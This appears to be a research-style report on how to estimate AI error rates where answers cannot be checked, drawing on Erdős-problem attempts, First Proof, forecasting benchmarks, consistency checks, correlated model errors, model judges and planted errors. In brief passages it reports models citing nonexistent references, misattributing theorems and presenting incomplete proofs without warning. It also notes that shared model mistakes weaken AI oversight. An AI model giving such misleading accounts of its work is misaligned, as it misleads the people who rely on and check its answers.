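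Jason Wei's verifier's law (section 1) implies much the same, and leads him to expect a "jagged edge" of ability. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* adds that people can make a task more checkable by preparing in advance. A programming problem is quick to mark once someone has written thorough tests for it. A developer might therefore do better to make some unchecked tasks checkable than to wait for transfer. Other tasks are harder to make checkable. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits most people would take years.

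Neither account measures how much skill transfers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more optimistic about transfer. Bowkis and colleagues summarize a February 2026 interview in which he suggested that reinforcement learning on an ever wider range of mostly verifiable tasks will generalize to other domains. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* that Amodei already sees plenty of generalization but still names the need for verification as one reason his forecasts could fail. Mowshowitz mostly agrees, but adds that models work less well outside the kinds of task they trained on. He also thinks more work is verifiable than people assume when the parts of a task are counted separately.

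The philosopher Toby Ord objected in June 2026 that gains on other work are smaller and may level off at a lower level. Smaller gains alone can produce such a plateau. Suppose a model starts with error rates of 40% on checkable tasks and 60% on other work, and each percentage point cut from the first rate cuts half a point from the second. When the error rate on checkable tasks has fallen to 10%, the rate on other work is 45%. With no errors on checkable tasks, it would still be 40%. Developers could then train on harder checkable tasks, and the gains might resume, but only if that training also transfers.

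On this reading, Amodei and Ord can both be right that skills transfer, but they disagree about how much. A company needs to know how much to decide whether to trust a model's research advice. In the experiments above, transfer ranged from almost complete to none, depending on the tasks, the training method and how much the test tasks differed from the training tasks.

Supporters of broad transfer can cite writing, which models do well even though it has no automatic check. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can easily judge writing. Developers can train on those judgements directly, or have models criticize their own drafts, so fluent prose doesn't show that practice on mathematics improved the models' writing. This reply weakens the example but doesn't show that transfer is absent. Better evidence would come from a skill that developers haven't trained and that people judge badly without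 help. METR's evaluation-design task (section 5) comes closer, but it yields only a coarse rating.

### What hidden answers cannot show

Every experiment in this section used tasks with known answers, which could make transfer look easier than it is on tasks without them. Hase and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to questions that almost no amount of human effort could label reliably, such as unsolved scientific problems.

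One reason is that the answers may have been in the models' training data. Llama-2's training data could have included some of the test questions. Even if it didn't, models are trained on a lot of competent human writing about school science, chess and everyday reasoning. Burns and colleagues call this "pretraining leakage" and note that it may make a strong student model's abilities artificially easy to draw out. A few imperfect labels may not be enough to draw out knowledge that no person has written down.

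Human supervisors' errors may also be easier to imitate than small models' errors, because future models will have trained on enormous amounts of human reasoning. In the weak-to-strong experiments, large students had some difficulty imitating small models' errors, which helped them outperform their supervisors. A student that has learned to predict what an expert would say will score well where the expert is right and repeat the expert's errors elsewhere. Researchers can't distinguish it from a student that has learned the truth by testing both on questions that experts answer correctly.

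The researchers also used the hidden answers to choose their methods. Burns and colleagues checked results against those answers many times while developing their methods, though they held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks as a safeguard. A developer working on uncheckable tasks would have to fix the method, its settings and the length of training in advance. The fairest estimate of success on such tasks comes from methods that researchers fixed on one task and then applied unchanged to another. Anthropic's agents came close to this standard on mathematics and code, where the researchers allowed changes to the settings but not to the method. The results ranged from 0.94 to worse than the supervisor.

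Some uncheckable work also has no agreed correct answers for an experiment to withhold. PGR requires a ceiling, which comes from training on correct answers. If two research directors disagree about what good advice is, training on their answers could produce two different ceilings, and the same model could have a high PGR against one and a low PGR against the other.

Bowkis and colleagues give an example from AI safety in which the answers are known but may measure the wrong thing. A developer wants a model that can design an experiment to reveal whether another AI system is honest. The developer trains the model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, since those results are known. The two tasks seem to require the same understanding. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty reliably, the model will become good at predicting the results of flawed tests, and it would still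 score well on held-out results from those tests.

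## Answers that could be checked only later

In the training experiments, the researchers knew the answers and hid them from the model. Models have also answered questions that nobody could check at the time, and mathematicians, computers or events have since settled some of them. These cases come closest to a direct test, because anyone can compare a model's record on the settled questions with its earlier error rate on a benchmark.

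### Unsolved questions from Stack Exchange

For *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 500 unsolved questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They started with about three million unanswered questions and kept those that were at least two years old and had many views and votes. Language models then discarded vague or easy questions, and people reviewed the rest. Most of the 500 concern mathematics and science, but some ask for things like the title of a half-remembered science-fiction novel.

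Experts can't read every answer that every model gives to 500 hard questions, so Nie and colleagues built "validators", procedures in which language models judge answers without an answer key. They compared validators on 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which has known answers. In the standard validator, a model first guesses the question from the answer, to check whether the answer addresses what the user asked. It then looks for factual and logical errors, and finally judges whether the answer is correct and complete. Each of these three stages runs three times, and the answer must pass every time.

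With OpenAI's o3 as the judge, this validator passed 34% of the right answers on the exam and about 11% of the wrong ones. Only 13% of all the answers were right, so just 31% of the answers it passed were right. The best version, which required both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to approve, raised that to 40%.

For 144 of the unsolved questions, at least one model's answer passed the standard validator. Nie and colleagues got verdicts on 91 of these from experts or the people who had asked them, and ten answers (11%) were right. A prediction based on the exam's 31% would have been too high by a factor of nearly three.

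The validator may have remained just as reliable. If it passed right and wrong answers at the same rates as on the exam, a drop in the share of right answers from 13% to 4% would produce the same 11%. About 12% of all answers would then pass, close to the best model's pass rate of 15%. On this reading, the validator's false acceptance rate stayed the same while the models' error rate rose. The figures would also fit a less reliable validator, and the validator did fail to catch many answers that cited nonexistent references.

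Nie and colleagues had beforehand tested the validators on 30 Stack Exchange questions with known answers and found them about as accurate there as on the exam. But when most answers are wrong, a validator can have high overall accuracy by rejecting nearly everything, even if few of the answers it passes are right. If only 4% of answers were right, the o3 validator's overall accuracy would rise from 82% to about 87%, but the share of right answers among those it passed would fall from 31% to 11%.

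The 11% is uncertain because nobody checked 53 of the questions. Depending on those, the true share could be anywhere from 7% to 44%. Nobody reviewed the answers the validator rejected either, and on the exam it rejected about two thirds of the correct answers.

Validators were also poor at ranking models. Nie and colleagues had six validators rank five models on the exam, and four of the models came first under at least one validator. Only the strongest validator produced the true order. On unsolved questions, nobody would know which validator was strongest.

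### Google DeepMind and the Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom's website lists more than a thousand problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini Deep Think model, on all 700 that the site then listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports what remained at each stage.

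| Stage | Problems | Share of the 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Tried | 700 | 100% |
| Solution passed Aletheia's own check | 212 | 30% |
| Mathematicians could mark the solution right or wrong | 200 | 29% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 9% |
| Correct answer to the problem Erdős intended | 13 | 1.9% |
| Correct and apparently new | 4 | 0.6% |

Of the 200 solutions that mathematicians could mark, 68.5% were fundamentally flawed. The error rate rises to 93.5% if it also includes the 50 valid proofs that didn't answer the intended problem. For example, Aletheia often interpreted a technical term using a standard meaning that differed from the convention on Bloom's site, which could make the problem trivial.

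Gemini Deep Think had earned 83% of the points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (section 5), and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) recounts that the olympiad officially certified the score. That score on problems with known solutions did not predict the 68.5% error rate in Aletheia's checked solutions to open Erdős problems. The comparison is rough, because Aletheia adds its own machinery to the model and olympiad problems always have a solution that a gifted teenager can find in a few hours. But the Erdős solutions had already passed Aletheia's own check, which should have made their error rate lower.

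The counts kept changing even after mathematicians had marked the solutions. The number of apparently new results fell from nine to four as experts, and later the public, found earlier solutions in the literature. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) still gives five new results and eight known ones, while the February 2026 version of the DeepMind paper gives four and nine. Five mathematicians also marked Aletheia's original solution to problem 1051. Four accepted it and one rejected it. They disagreed about whether a step described as "standard" needed a proof, and debate did not resolve the disagreement.

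### First Proof

Erdős problems have been public for decades, so a model may have learned a solution in training without anyone knowing. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) describes how eleven mathematicians avoided this in February 2026 by posing ten questions from their own research and encrypting the answers until people had tried the questions on AI systems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) gives an internal model's attempts at all ten. But the organizers did not formally grade any of the solutions or verify that the systems had worked without human help.

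Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) did both in a second round, reported in *First Proof Second Batch*. They ran four AI systems themselves on ten new problems, each with an unpublished human proof of at most eight pages. Thirty specialists refereed the solutions without knowing which system had written them. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

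| System | Main model | Solutions that passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zürich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 of 9 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 10 | $1,014 |

In all, 22 of the 39 solutions failed, an error rate of 56%. A technical fault left ProofCouncil with nine solutions instead of ten, and other faults corrupted part of Momus's run. UCLA's system cost about 41 times as much as plain ChatGPT 5.5 Pro but passed on the same five problems. Their errors were so strongly correlated that a user who already had a proof from one system would have learned little from the other's.

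The error rate also depends on how the organizers chose the problems. They first tried candidate problems on several strong models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a 30-minute limit. None of these models solved any of the ten problems used in the test. The organizers did not try GPT-5.5 Pro beforehand. Problems that similar models have already failed should produce a higher error rate than ordinary research questions.

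The time people needed was a poor guide to which problems the systems would solve. One problem, in lattice theory, took its two authors four to five months of serious effort, and both GPT-5.5 Pro systems that returned a solution solved it essentially flawlessly. No system solved a problem about matroids (structures that generalize the idea of independence in algebra), although its authors thought an advanced graduate student could. The systems did best when a problem resembled published work. Three of them solved a problem about paper Möbius bands by adapting its author's earlier paper.

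Referees noticed that the solutions often treated routine steps in detail and passed quickly over the hardest one. In one case ChatGPT 5.5 Pro deduced the required result from an almost identical theorem, which it attributed to an earlier paper that doesn't contain it. In another, it misquoted a result in a way the referees thought a non-expert would struggle to notice. At least four of the 22 failed solutions included a statement that the proof was incomplete, which would have warned a reader who couldn't follow the mathematics, but many of the others included no such warning.

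### Proofs that a computer can check

First Proof needed 30 referees for 39 short papers. Proofs written in Lean, a language for formal mathematics, don't need referees to establish that they are valid, because a small trusted program, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Lean can therefore let a computer check answers that people can't, even when nobody knows the answer beforehand.

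An example is a problem from 1931, listed as problem 1 on Bloom's site. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different subsets have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of *n* numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, report that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture in Lean. They are confident that the proof is correct, although mathematicians do not yet fully understand it.

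Lean's kernel checks only the statement it receives, so someone has to confirm that this is the statement people care about. That can be hard for Erdős problems. Aletheia correctly solved problem 75 as given on Bloom's site, which had copied it accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but outside experts found that Erdős had misstated the problem there. Lean's false acceptance rate is practically zero for the formal statement, but it could be much higher for the intended question, since 50 of Aletheia's solutions were valid but did not answer the question intended.

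A model can also fail a Lean test even though its argument is sound. If the argument relies on published theorems missing from Lean's library, the model has to prove those theorems too. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that scores on Lean tests may therefore substantially understate a model's mathematical ability.

### Successes without a count of attempts

A verified proof of a famous conjecture shows that a model can solve such a problem, but an error rate can't be calculated from a single success. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented a selection of ten solved problems, all with Lean proofs. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried. Adamczewski and Bloom call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator". Ten successes could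 be half of 20 attempts or 1% of 1,000.

Two months later, OpenAI released a much larger set of results in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* and said how many problems it had tried. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count each group as one problem, which gives a success rate of about 9%, or 6% if only full solutions count. Complete Lean proofs came with 42% of the results, but four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Three withdrawals out of 372 is an error rate of under 1%, but that is a minimum, since few people had had time to read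 the results without Lean proofs.

A database of people's attempts at Erdős problems showed a success rate of 1–2% in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. Aletheia's 13 correct answers out of 700 are in the same range, although nine of those were already in the literature.

Adamczewski and Bloom set the list of problems before testing the models. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each of five models got one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%). The other four, two earlier OpenAI models and two Claude models, solved none.

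Further attempts, some with larger budgets, brought GPT-6 Astra's total to five. The results also showed that an average success rate is a poor guide to any one problem. The model solved one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four, but failed in all 172 attempts at 56 others. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that by October 29, people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, many through OpenAI's October release.

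Success rates on new mathematics in 2026 ranged from 0% to 67%, depending on the model, the budget and, above all, who chose the problems and how. No single benchmark score could have predicted all of these rates. A buyer would need to know which problem set most resembled their own questions.

The 3% success rate also counts attempts that produced no answer as failures. In its 66 unsuccessful benchmark attempts, GPT-6 Astra ran out of budget without a proof that Lean would accept, so a user would have received no answer. Aletheia had no such check and delivered 137 flawed solutions along with the 63 valid ones. For a company that acts on a model's answers, whether the model fails by giving no answer or a wrong one may matter more than the success rate.

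### Scoring forecasts

Nobody can mark a single forecast of "70% chance" right or wrong, even after the outcome is known, so researchers use the Brier score from section 4. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) traces the score to a 1950 paper in a meteorology journal. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and it rains, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it stays dry, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

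The score rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe. Suppose the true chance of rain is 70%. Someone who reports 70% will score 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 on average. Someone who exaggerates to 90% will average 0.25, no better than someone who always reports 50%.

Brier scores can be compared only on the same questions, or after adjusting for difficulty. If only 5% of the events on a list happen, a forecaster who answers 5% every time scores about 0.05 without knowing anything about the individual events. On questions split evenly between yes and no, 0.05 would be an excellent score.

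*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests models on a regularly replaced set of 1,000 automatically generated questions about future events. Since nobody knows the answers when the models submit their forecasts, the answers can't have leaked into the training data. Expert forecasters and members of the public also answered 200 of the questions, and the experts beat every model. Models that users rated higher on Chatbot Arena tended to forecast better, with a correlation of roughly 0.7. By the reasoning in section 3, a correlation of that size is enough to separate strong models from weak ones but leaves about half of the variation in forecasting performance unexplained.

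The gap to the experts has since narrowed. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute expected models to catch up around the end of 2026 if the trend continued. Professional forecasters also clearly beat AI systems on the forecasting site Metaculus in early 2025, according to a Metaculus report cited in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026). By then models were already getting most questions right on the qualifying exams for the mathematical olympiad (section 5), so high exam scores did not yet mean expert-level forecasts.

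This may be partly because forecasting depends on finding recent information, which most exams don't test. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) argues that good search is perhaps the most important part of a good forecast. It also criticizes the questions in these forecasting tests, which include the future ratings of chess players and the rankings of podcasts. A company that wants to know whether a research program will succeed can't learn much from a model's score on such questions.

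### Human records on near and distant questions

People were making long-range forecasts well before models were, and researchers have compared some of these forecasts with the same people's short-range records. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated risks to humanity up to 2100. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by then at 1%, and the median specialist in the relevant risks at 6%.

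In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and experts gave estimates of long-run risks that nobody can check for decades. They also answered questions whose answers were known by 2025. If the forecasters who were more accurate on those questions had also given lower (or higher) estimates of the long-run risks, that would have been a reason to favor their estimates. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) found no clear relation between forecasters' accuracy and their long-run risk estimates, and superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate.

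This result shows only that short-range accuracy did not favor either side of the disagreement. Accurate short-range forecasters may still be better at long-range forecasts, because nobody knows yet whose long-range forecasts are right. A relation would also have been hard to detect among participants of similar ability, for the same reason that correlations between benchmarks shrink among similar models (section 3).

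In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) could also score the distant forecasts. The predictions, made in 1988 and 1997, covered which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change over periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also declined faster with time on topics where specialists had no advantage in the short run.

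That is some of the best evidence that a record on checkable questions carries over to questions whose answers come much later. Forecasters with a short-range advantage on a topic also stayed accurate for longer on that topic. But the study covers only two topics, which Tetlock and colleagues chose because they change slowly, and a forecaster can do fairly well on such topics by predicting that little will change. Also, unlike models, the forecasters hadn't been selected for high scores on short-range questions.

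### Whether settled questions resemble the rest

Every result in this section comes from questions that were eventually settled, which may differ from questions that stay open. In mathematics, the problems solved first are likely to be easier. Feng and colleagues think that the problems Aletheia solved had stayed open because they were obscure, and that the right expert could have easily solved nearly all of them. An AI could therefore have a low error rate on settled problems and a high one on the rest.

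Erdős problems are also an unusual kind of question. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes the most famous one that AI has solved as simple to explain but mathematically deep. Much professional work instead involves questions that take pages to explain and answers that depend on details of the situation. First Proof's 56% error rate, by contrast, could be too high for ordinary research questions, because its organizers kept only problems that several strong models had failed.

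One way to test the objection is to group settled questions by how long they took to settle. If a model's forecasts are as good at two years as at two months, good forecasts at ten years are more plausible. If they get steadily worse, an estimate for ten years should allow for that, as the accuracy of the border forecasts suggests. This test works for questions whose answers arrive late, but not for those where people will still disagree about the standard in ten years, because those questions never enter the data.

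Mathematics has questions of that kind too, such as which problems deserve attention and which definitions to introduce. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues consider deciding these at least as important as proving things, but they know of no concrete way to measure how well AI does it. Adamczewski and Bloom note that their benchmark tests whether models can solve problems, not whether they can find them. Advice about which research to fund is closer to finding problems than to solving them, so even a perfect score on all 68 conjectures would be only indirect evidence of how good that advice is.

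A company can make part of a model's advice checkable by asking for forecasts with it. If the model recommends ten projects, it can also estimate the chance that each will meet a stated goal within a year, and the company can calculate a Brier score when the year is over. But the score will cover only the projects the company funds, so if the company follows the model's advice, it won't find out how the projects the model advised against would have done.

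## Estimating errors without an answer key

Some answers can't be checked for years, and others can never be checked, so researchers have looked for signs of error in unchecked answers. By the theorem in section 2, estimating an error rate from these answers requires some assumption. Each method makes a different assumption, such as that different models make different mistakes, or that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones.

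### Contradictory answers

If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage, the forecasts can't both be right. We can tell this before the tournament, though we can't tell from the contradiction alone which forecast is wrong. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, used such contradictions to find errors in answers that people can't check.

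"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" looks for errors by testing whether a model's answers contradict each other. One test used Leela, a chess program that plays far better than any person. In positions without pawns or castling rights, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who is winning. Yet in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions, it changed Leela's evaluation by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). GPT-4's forecasts were much less consistent. In 11% of cases, the probabilities it gave for an event happening and not happening added up to less than 80% or more than 120%. GPT-3.5 Turbo made bail decisions using the records of 1,560 real suspects, and in 78 cases it denied bail but would have granted it to the same suspect with a worse criminal record.

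Contradictions set a minimum on the error rate. If a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and their 100 opposites, and contradicts itself on 12 pairs, at least 12 of the 200 answers (6%) are wrong. But the model could have got both answers wrong in each of the other 88 pairs, so the error rate could be as high as 94%. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about how often the model gets both answers in a pair wrong. A model with an error rate of 20% contradicts itself on 32% of pairs if its errors are independent, and on none if it always gets both answers right or both wrong.

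In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether more consistent models also make better forecasts. They measured inconsistency by the profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading against a model's forecasts. If a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning an election, a bettor can sell it a ticket on each party for 60 cents that pays $1 if that party wins. The bettor collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. The researchers applied ten such checks to several models and compared the models' inconsistency with their Brier scores, a measure of forecast error, once the outcomes were known. A positive correlation between the two means that the more consistent models forecast better.

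| Correlation with the Brier score | Questions from prediction sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional check | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation check | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on MMLU, an exam in many subjects | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The conditional check did best, with a correlation of 0.92. For example, a model that gives a drug a 50% chance of approval, and a 40% chance of meeting its sales target if approved, should give a 20% chance that both happen. The combined checks are a fairer guide, because 0.92 is the highest of 40 correlations across two measures of inconsistency, and Paleka and colleagues tested few models. The combined checks predicted forecasting skill slightly better than the exam did on the measure in the table, and clearly better on the other measure (0.85, compared with 0.66 for the exam). Part of the correlation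 arises because stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate.

Making a model more consistent may not make it more accurate, even if consistency and accuracy are highly correlated across models. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, its accuracy did not reliably improve, and neither did its consistency on checks they hadn't targeted. A model that always answers 50% passes several of the checks, even though its forecasts contain no information about the events. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* reports that a language model not trained for the task could remove every contradiction from a set of forecasts but made the Brier score 4% worse. A model trained for the task improved the score by 9.3% and removed 82–90% of the inconsistency, but its training relied partly on an answer key, the outcomes of past events.

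All these forecasts were about events that were settled within months. Paleka and colleagues also released 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, which will show whether consistency predicts accuracy over several years.

### Consistent errors

Asking a model the same question many times can reveal only the errors that vary from one attempt to the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use a standard formula to separate these from the errors that a model repeats:

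error = bias² + variance.

Suppose a project will cost $10 million, and a model's repeated estimates average $12 million with a standard deviation of $1 million. The average squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, or 2² + 1² = 5 in squared millions of dollars. Averaging ten estimates cuts the variance from 1 to 0.1 but leaves the bias at 2, so the error falls to 4.1. Someone who doesn't know the true cost can measure the variance from the spread of the estimates, but can't measure the bias, which causes most of the error. The averaged estimates look very reliable because they barely differ from one another.

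Hägele and colleagues found that the share of error due to variance on science questions, coding problems and safety tests rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Repeated attempts should therefore reveal more of the error in long pieces of work. But these tasks had well-defined correct answers, which the researchers needed to measure bias. They also warn that if training rewards the wrong thing, the resulting bias will make up most of the error as models improve. Training on people's approval can reward the wrong thing (section 6), so consistent errors may be more common in uncheckable work than in these tests.

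### Agreement between models

A second model may not share the first one's bias, so disagreement between models can reveal errors that repetition can't. The method with the most detailed theory builds on the linear relationship between image classifiers' accuracy on familiar data and their accuracy on new data (section 3). *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that when this relationship holds, the rate at which pairs of neural networks agree follows nearly the same line. Researchers can measure agreement without knowing the correct answers.

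Suppose pairs of classifiers that agree on 90% of familiar photographs agree on 78% of new ones, and other pairs show the same shift on the stretched scale from section 3. A classifier that errs on 5% of familiar photographs should then err on about 13% of new ones. If the agreement rates don't form a line, the researcher knows not to use the method. *Agreement-on-the-Line* does not claim the pattern is universal, and *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) names two datasets where the accuracy line itself fails: the tissue samples in section 3 and SearchQA, a set of trivia questions.

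Agreement between models has been a good guide to their accuracy in some tests of current models. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) had three models infer people's ethnicity from their names in eight settings. The rate at which all three agreed correlated at 0.94 with their accuracy. In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026), models read the direction of symbols on eye charts. A model's rate of agreement with the most common answer was close to its accuracy, even for a poor model (44.2% agreement and 43.0% accuracy). The method worked because the most common answer was usually correct. On one chart where every symbol pointed right, however, the models agreed because they shared a tendency to answer "right".

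Agreement may therefore be better for ranking models by accuracy than for estimating how accurate each one is. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) tested two methods that estimate models' accuracy from their answers alone. Both ranked the models almost perfectly (rank correlation of 0.97) but overestimated every model's accuracy, one by an average of 10 points and the other by 14.

### When models share mistakes

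Estimates like these can be too high because models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined two leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random choices. On the other, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

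An invented example shows how much correlated errors matter. Suppose two models each get 20% of four-option questions wrong. If their errors are independent, they are both wrong on 4% of questions and choose the same wrong answer on a third of those. They agree on 65% of all questions, and only 2% of the answers they agree on are wrong. Now suppose instead that they are both wrong on 15% of questions and choose the same wrong answer on 60% of those. They agree on 84% of questions, and about 11% of the answers they agree on are wrong. Someone without an answer key might conclude from the higher agreement that the models were more accurate, though each still gets 20% of its answers wrong.

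Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and design. They note that *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If this continues, agreement between models will become a weaker check as they improve. However, models still differ somewhat. *Three Ceilings* (2026) cites research by Gorecki and Hardt in which few people had every model decide against them.

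A majority vote helps less when models make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but nobody could have picked out the right answer without the key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions on MMLU-Pro that all 37 of its models got wrong. All 37 chose the same wrong answer to one question, and 36 did so on six more. The answer key may be wrong on some of these questions, in which case the models were right.

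Forecasts seem to show the same pattern, but the evidence is harder to interpret. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 questions. Here, an error is the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Even perfect forecasters have correlated errors by this measure. For example, two forecasters who both give every fair coin toss a 50% chance of heads have identical errors. The high correlation therefore reflects both shared mistakes and chance outcomes that no model could have predicted.

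### Model judges

A company can have one model mark another's answers instead of comparing their answers, but shared mistakes affect this method too. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the marker, because any wrong answer they shared with it counted as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because their right answers counted as wrong on questions the marker had got wrong.

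Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, measured how much a judge depends on having the answers. They asked 755 questions about a type of solar cell, such as what the median efficiency is for cells made in a certain way, and calculated the correct answers from a database of 45,441 devices. Six systems using the same small language model produced 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were right. Claude Opus 5.5 then judged every answer under three conditions.

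| What the judge had | κ | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Accuracy by the judge's marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer key | 0.982 | 0.1% | 2.3% | 20.1% |
| Retrieved passages and database queries | 0.576 | 8.9% | 33.2% | 20.8% |
| Only the question and the answer | 0.557 | 11.1% | 30.7% | 23.0% |

Cohen's κ measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

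When given only the question and the answer, the judge matched the answer key on 84.9% of answers. Because most answers were wrong, a judge that accepted the same share of answers at random would have matched the key on 66%. The judge's score was therefore just over halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

In the middle row, the judge estimated accuracy at 20.8%, almost exactly the true figure, even though it marked many answers incorrectly. It happened to accept about as many wrong answers as it rejected right ones. The estimate would have been good enough for a company that needed only the average, but a company that used the accepted answers would have acted on many wrong ones.

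Database answers were the hardest to judge. One of the six systems could query the database, and 52.6% of its answers were right. Given only the question and the answer, Claude accepted 46.6% of this system's wrong answers and estimated its accuracy at 66.4%. It accepted 6–11% of wrong answers from the systems that searched text. When Claude could also see the database queries and their results, it caught errors such as calculating a mean instead of a median, but still accepted 26% of the wrong answers, compared with 0.8% when it had the answer key.

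A company might try to correct the judge's figures using error rates from work it can check. With the notation of section 1, a judge that wrongly accepts a share *a* of wrong answers and wrongly rejects a share *r* of right ones implies a true accuracy of

(reported accuracy − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *r*).

With Claude's average error rates over all six systems, 11.1% and 30.7%, this formula changes the estimate for the database system from 66.4% to 95%. The true figure is 52.6%, so the correction makes the estimate much worse. The correction works only if the judge's error rates carry over from one kind of answer to another, and here they didn't, even though all the answers were to the same 755 questions.

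Two smaller judges did worse. With only the question and answer, both gave the top rank to the system that looked nothing up, though it was the least accurate, with 4.2% of its answers right. These results are partly due to missing information, since no judge could calculate a median over hundreds of papers from a few passages. A judge with its own access to the database might do much better. But someone judging a research strategy also lacks most of the information they need.

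### Planted errors

A company can estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by planting errors of its own. Suppose it adds 50 errors to a long AI-written report, and the reviewers find 40 of them along with 24 errors that were already there. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewers also found 80% of the real errors. The report then had 24/0.8 = 30 real errors, and the reviewers missed 6 of them.

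If real errors are half as easy to find, the reviewers found 40% of them. The report then had 24/0.4 = 60 real errors, and 36 remain, six times as many. The reviewers' results would be the same under either assumption, so they can't show which is right. The estimate also requires someone to confirm that the 24 other errors are real. If 8 of them are false alarms, the 80% assumption gives 20 real errors, and 4 remain.

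How easy planted errors are to find depends on their source. In *FLAWS* (2025), language models planted errors in scientific papers, and the ones GPT-5 planted were generally harder to find than the ones Gemini 2.5 Pro planted. A company could therefore get different estimates for the same report by changing the model that plants the errors.

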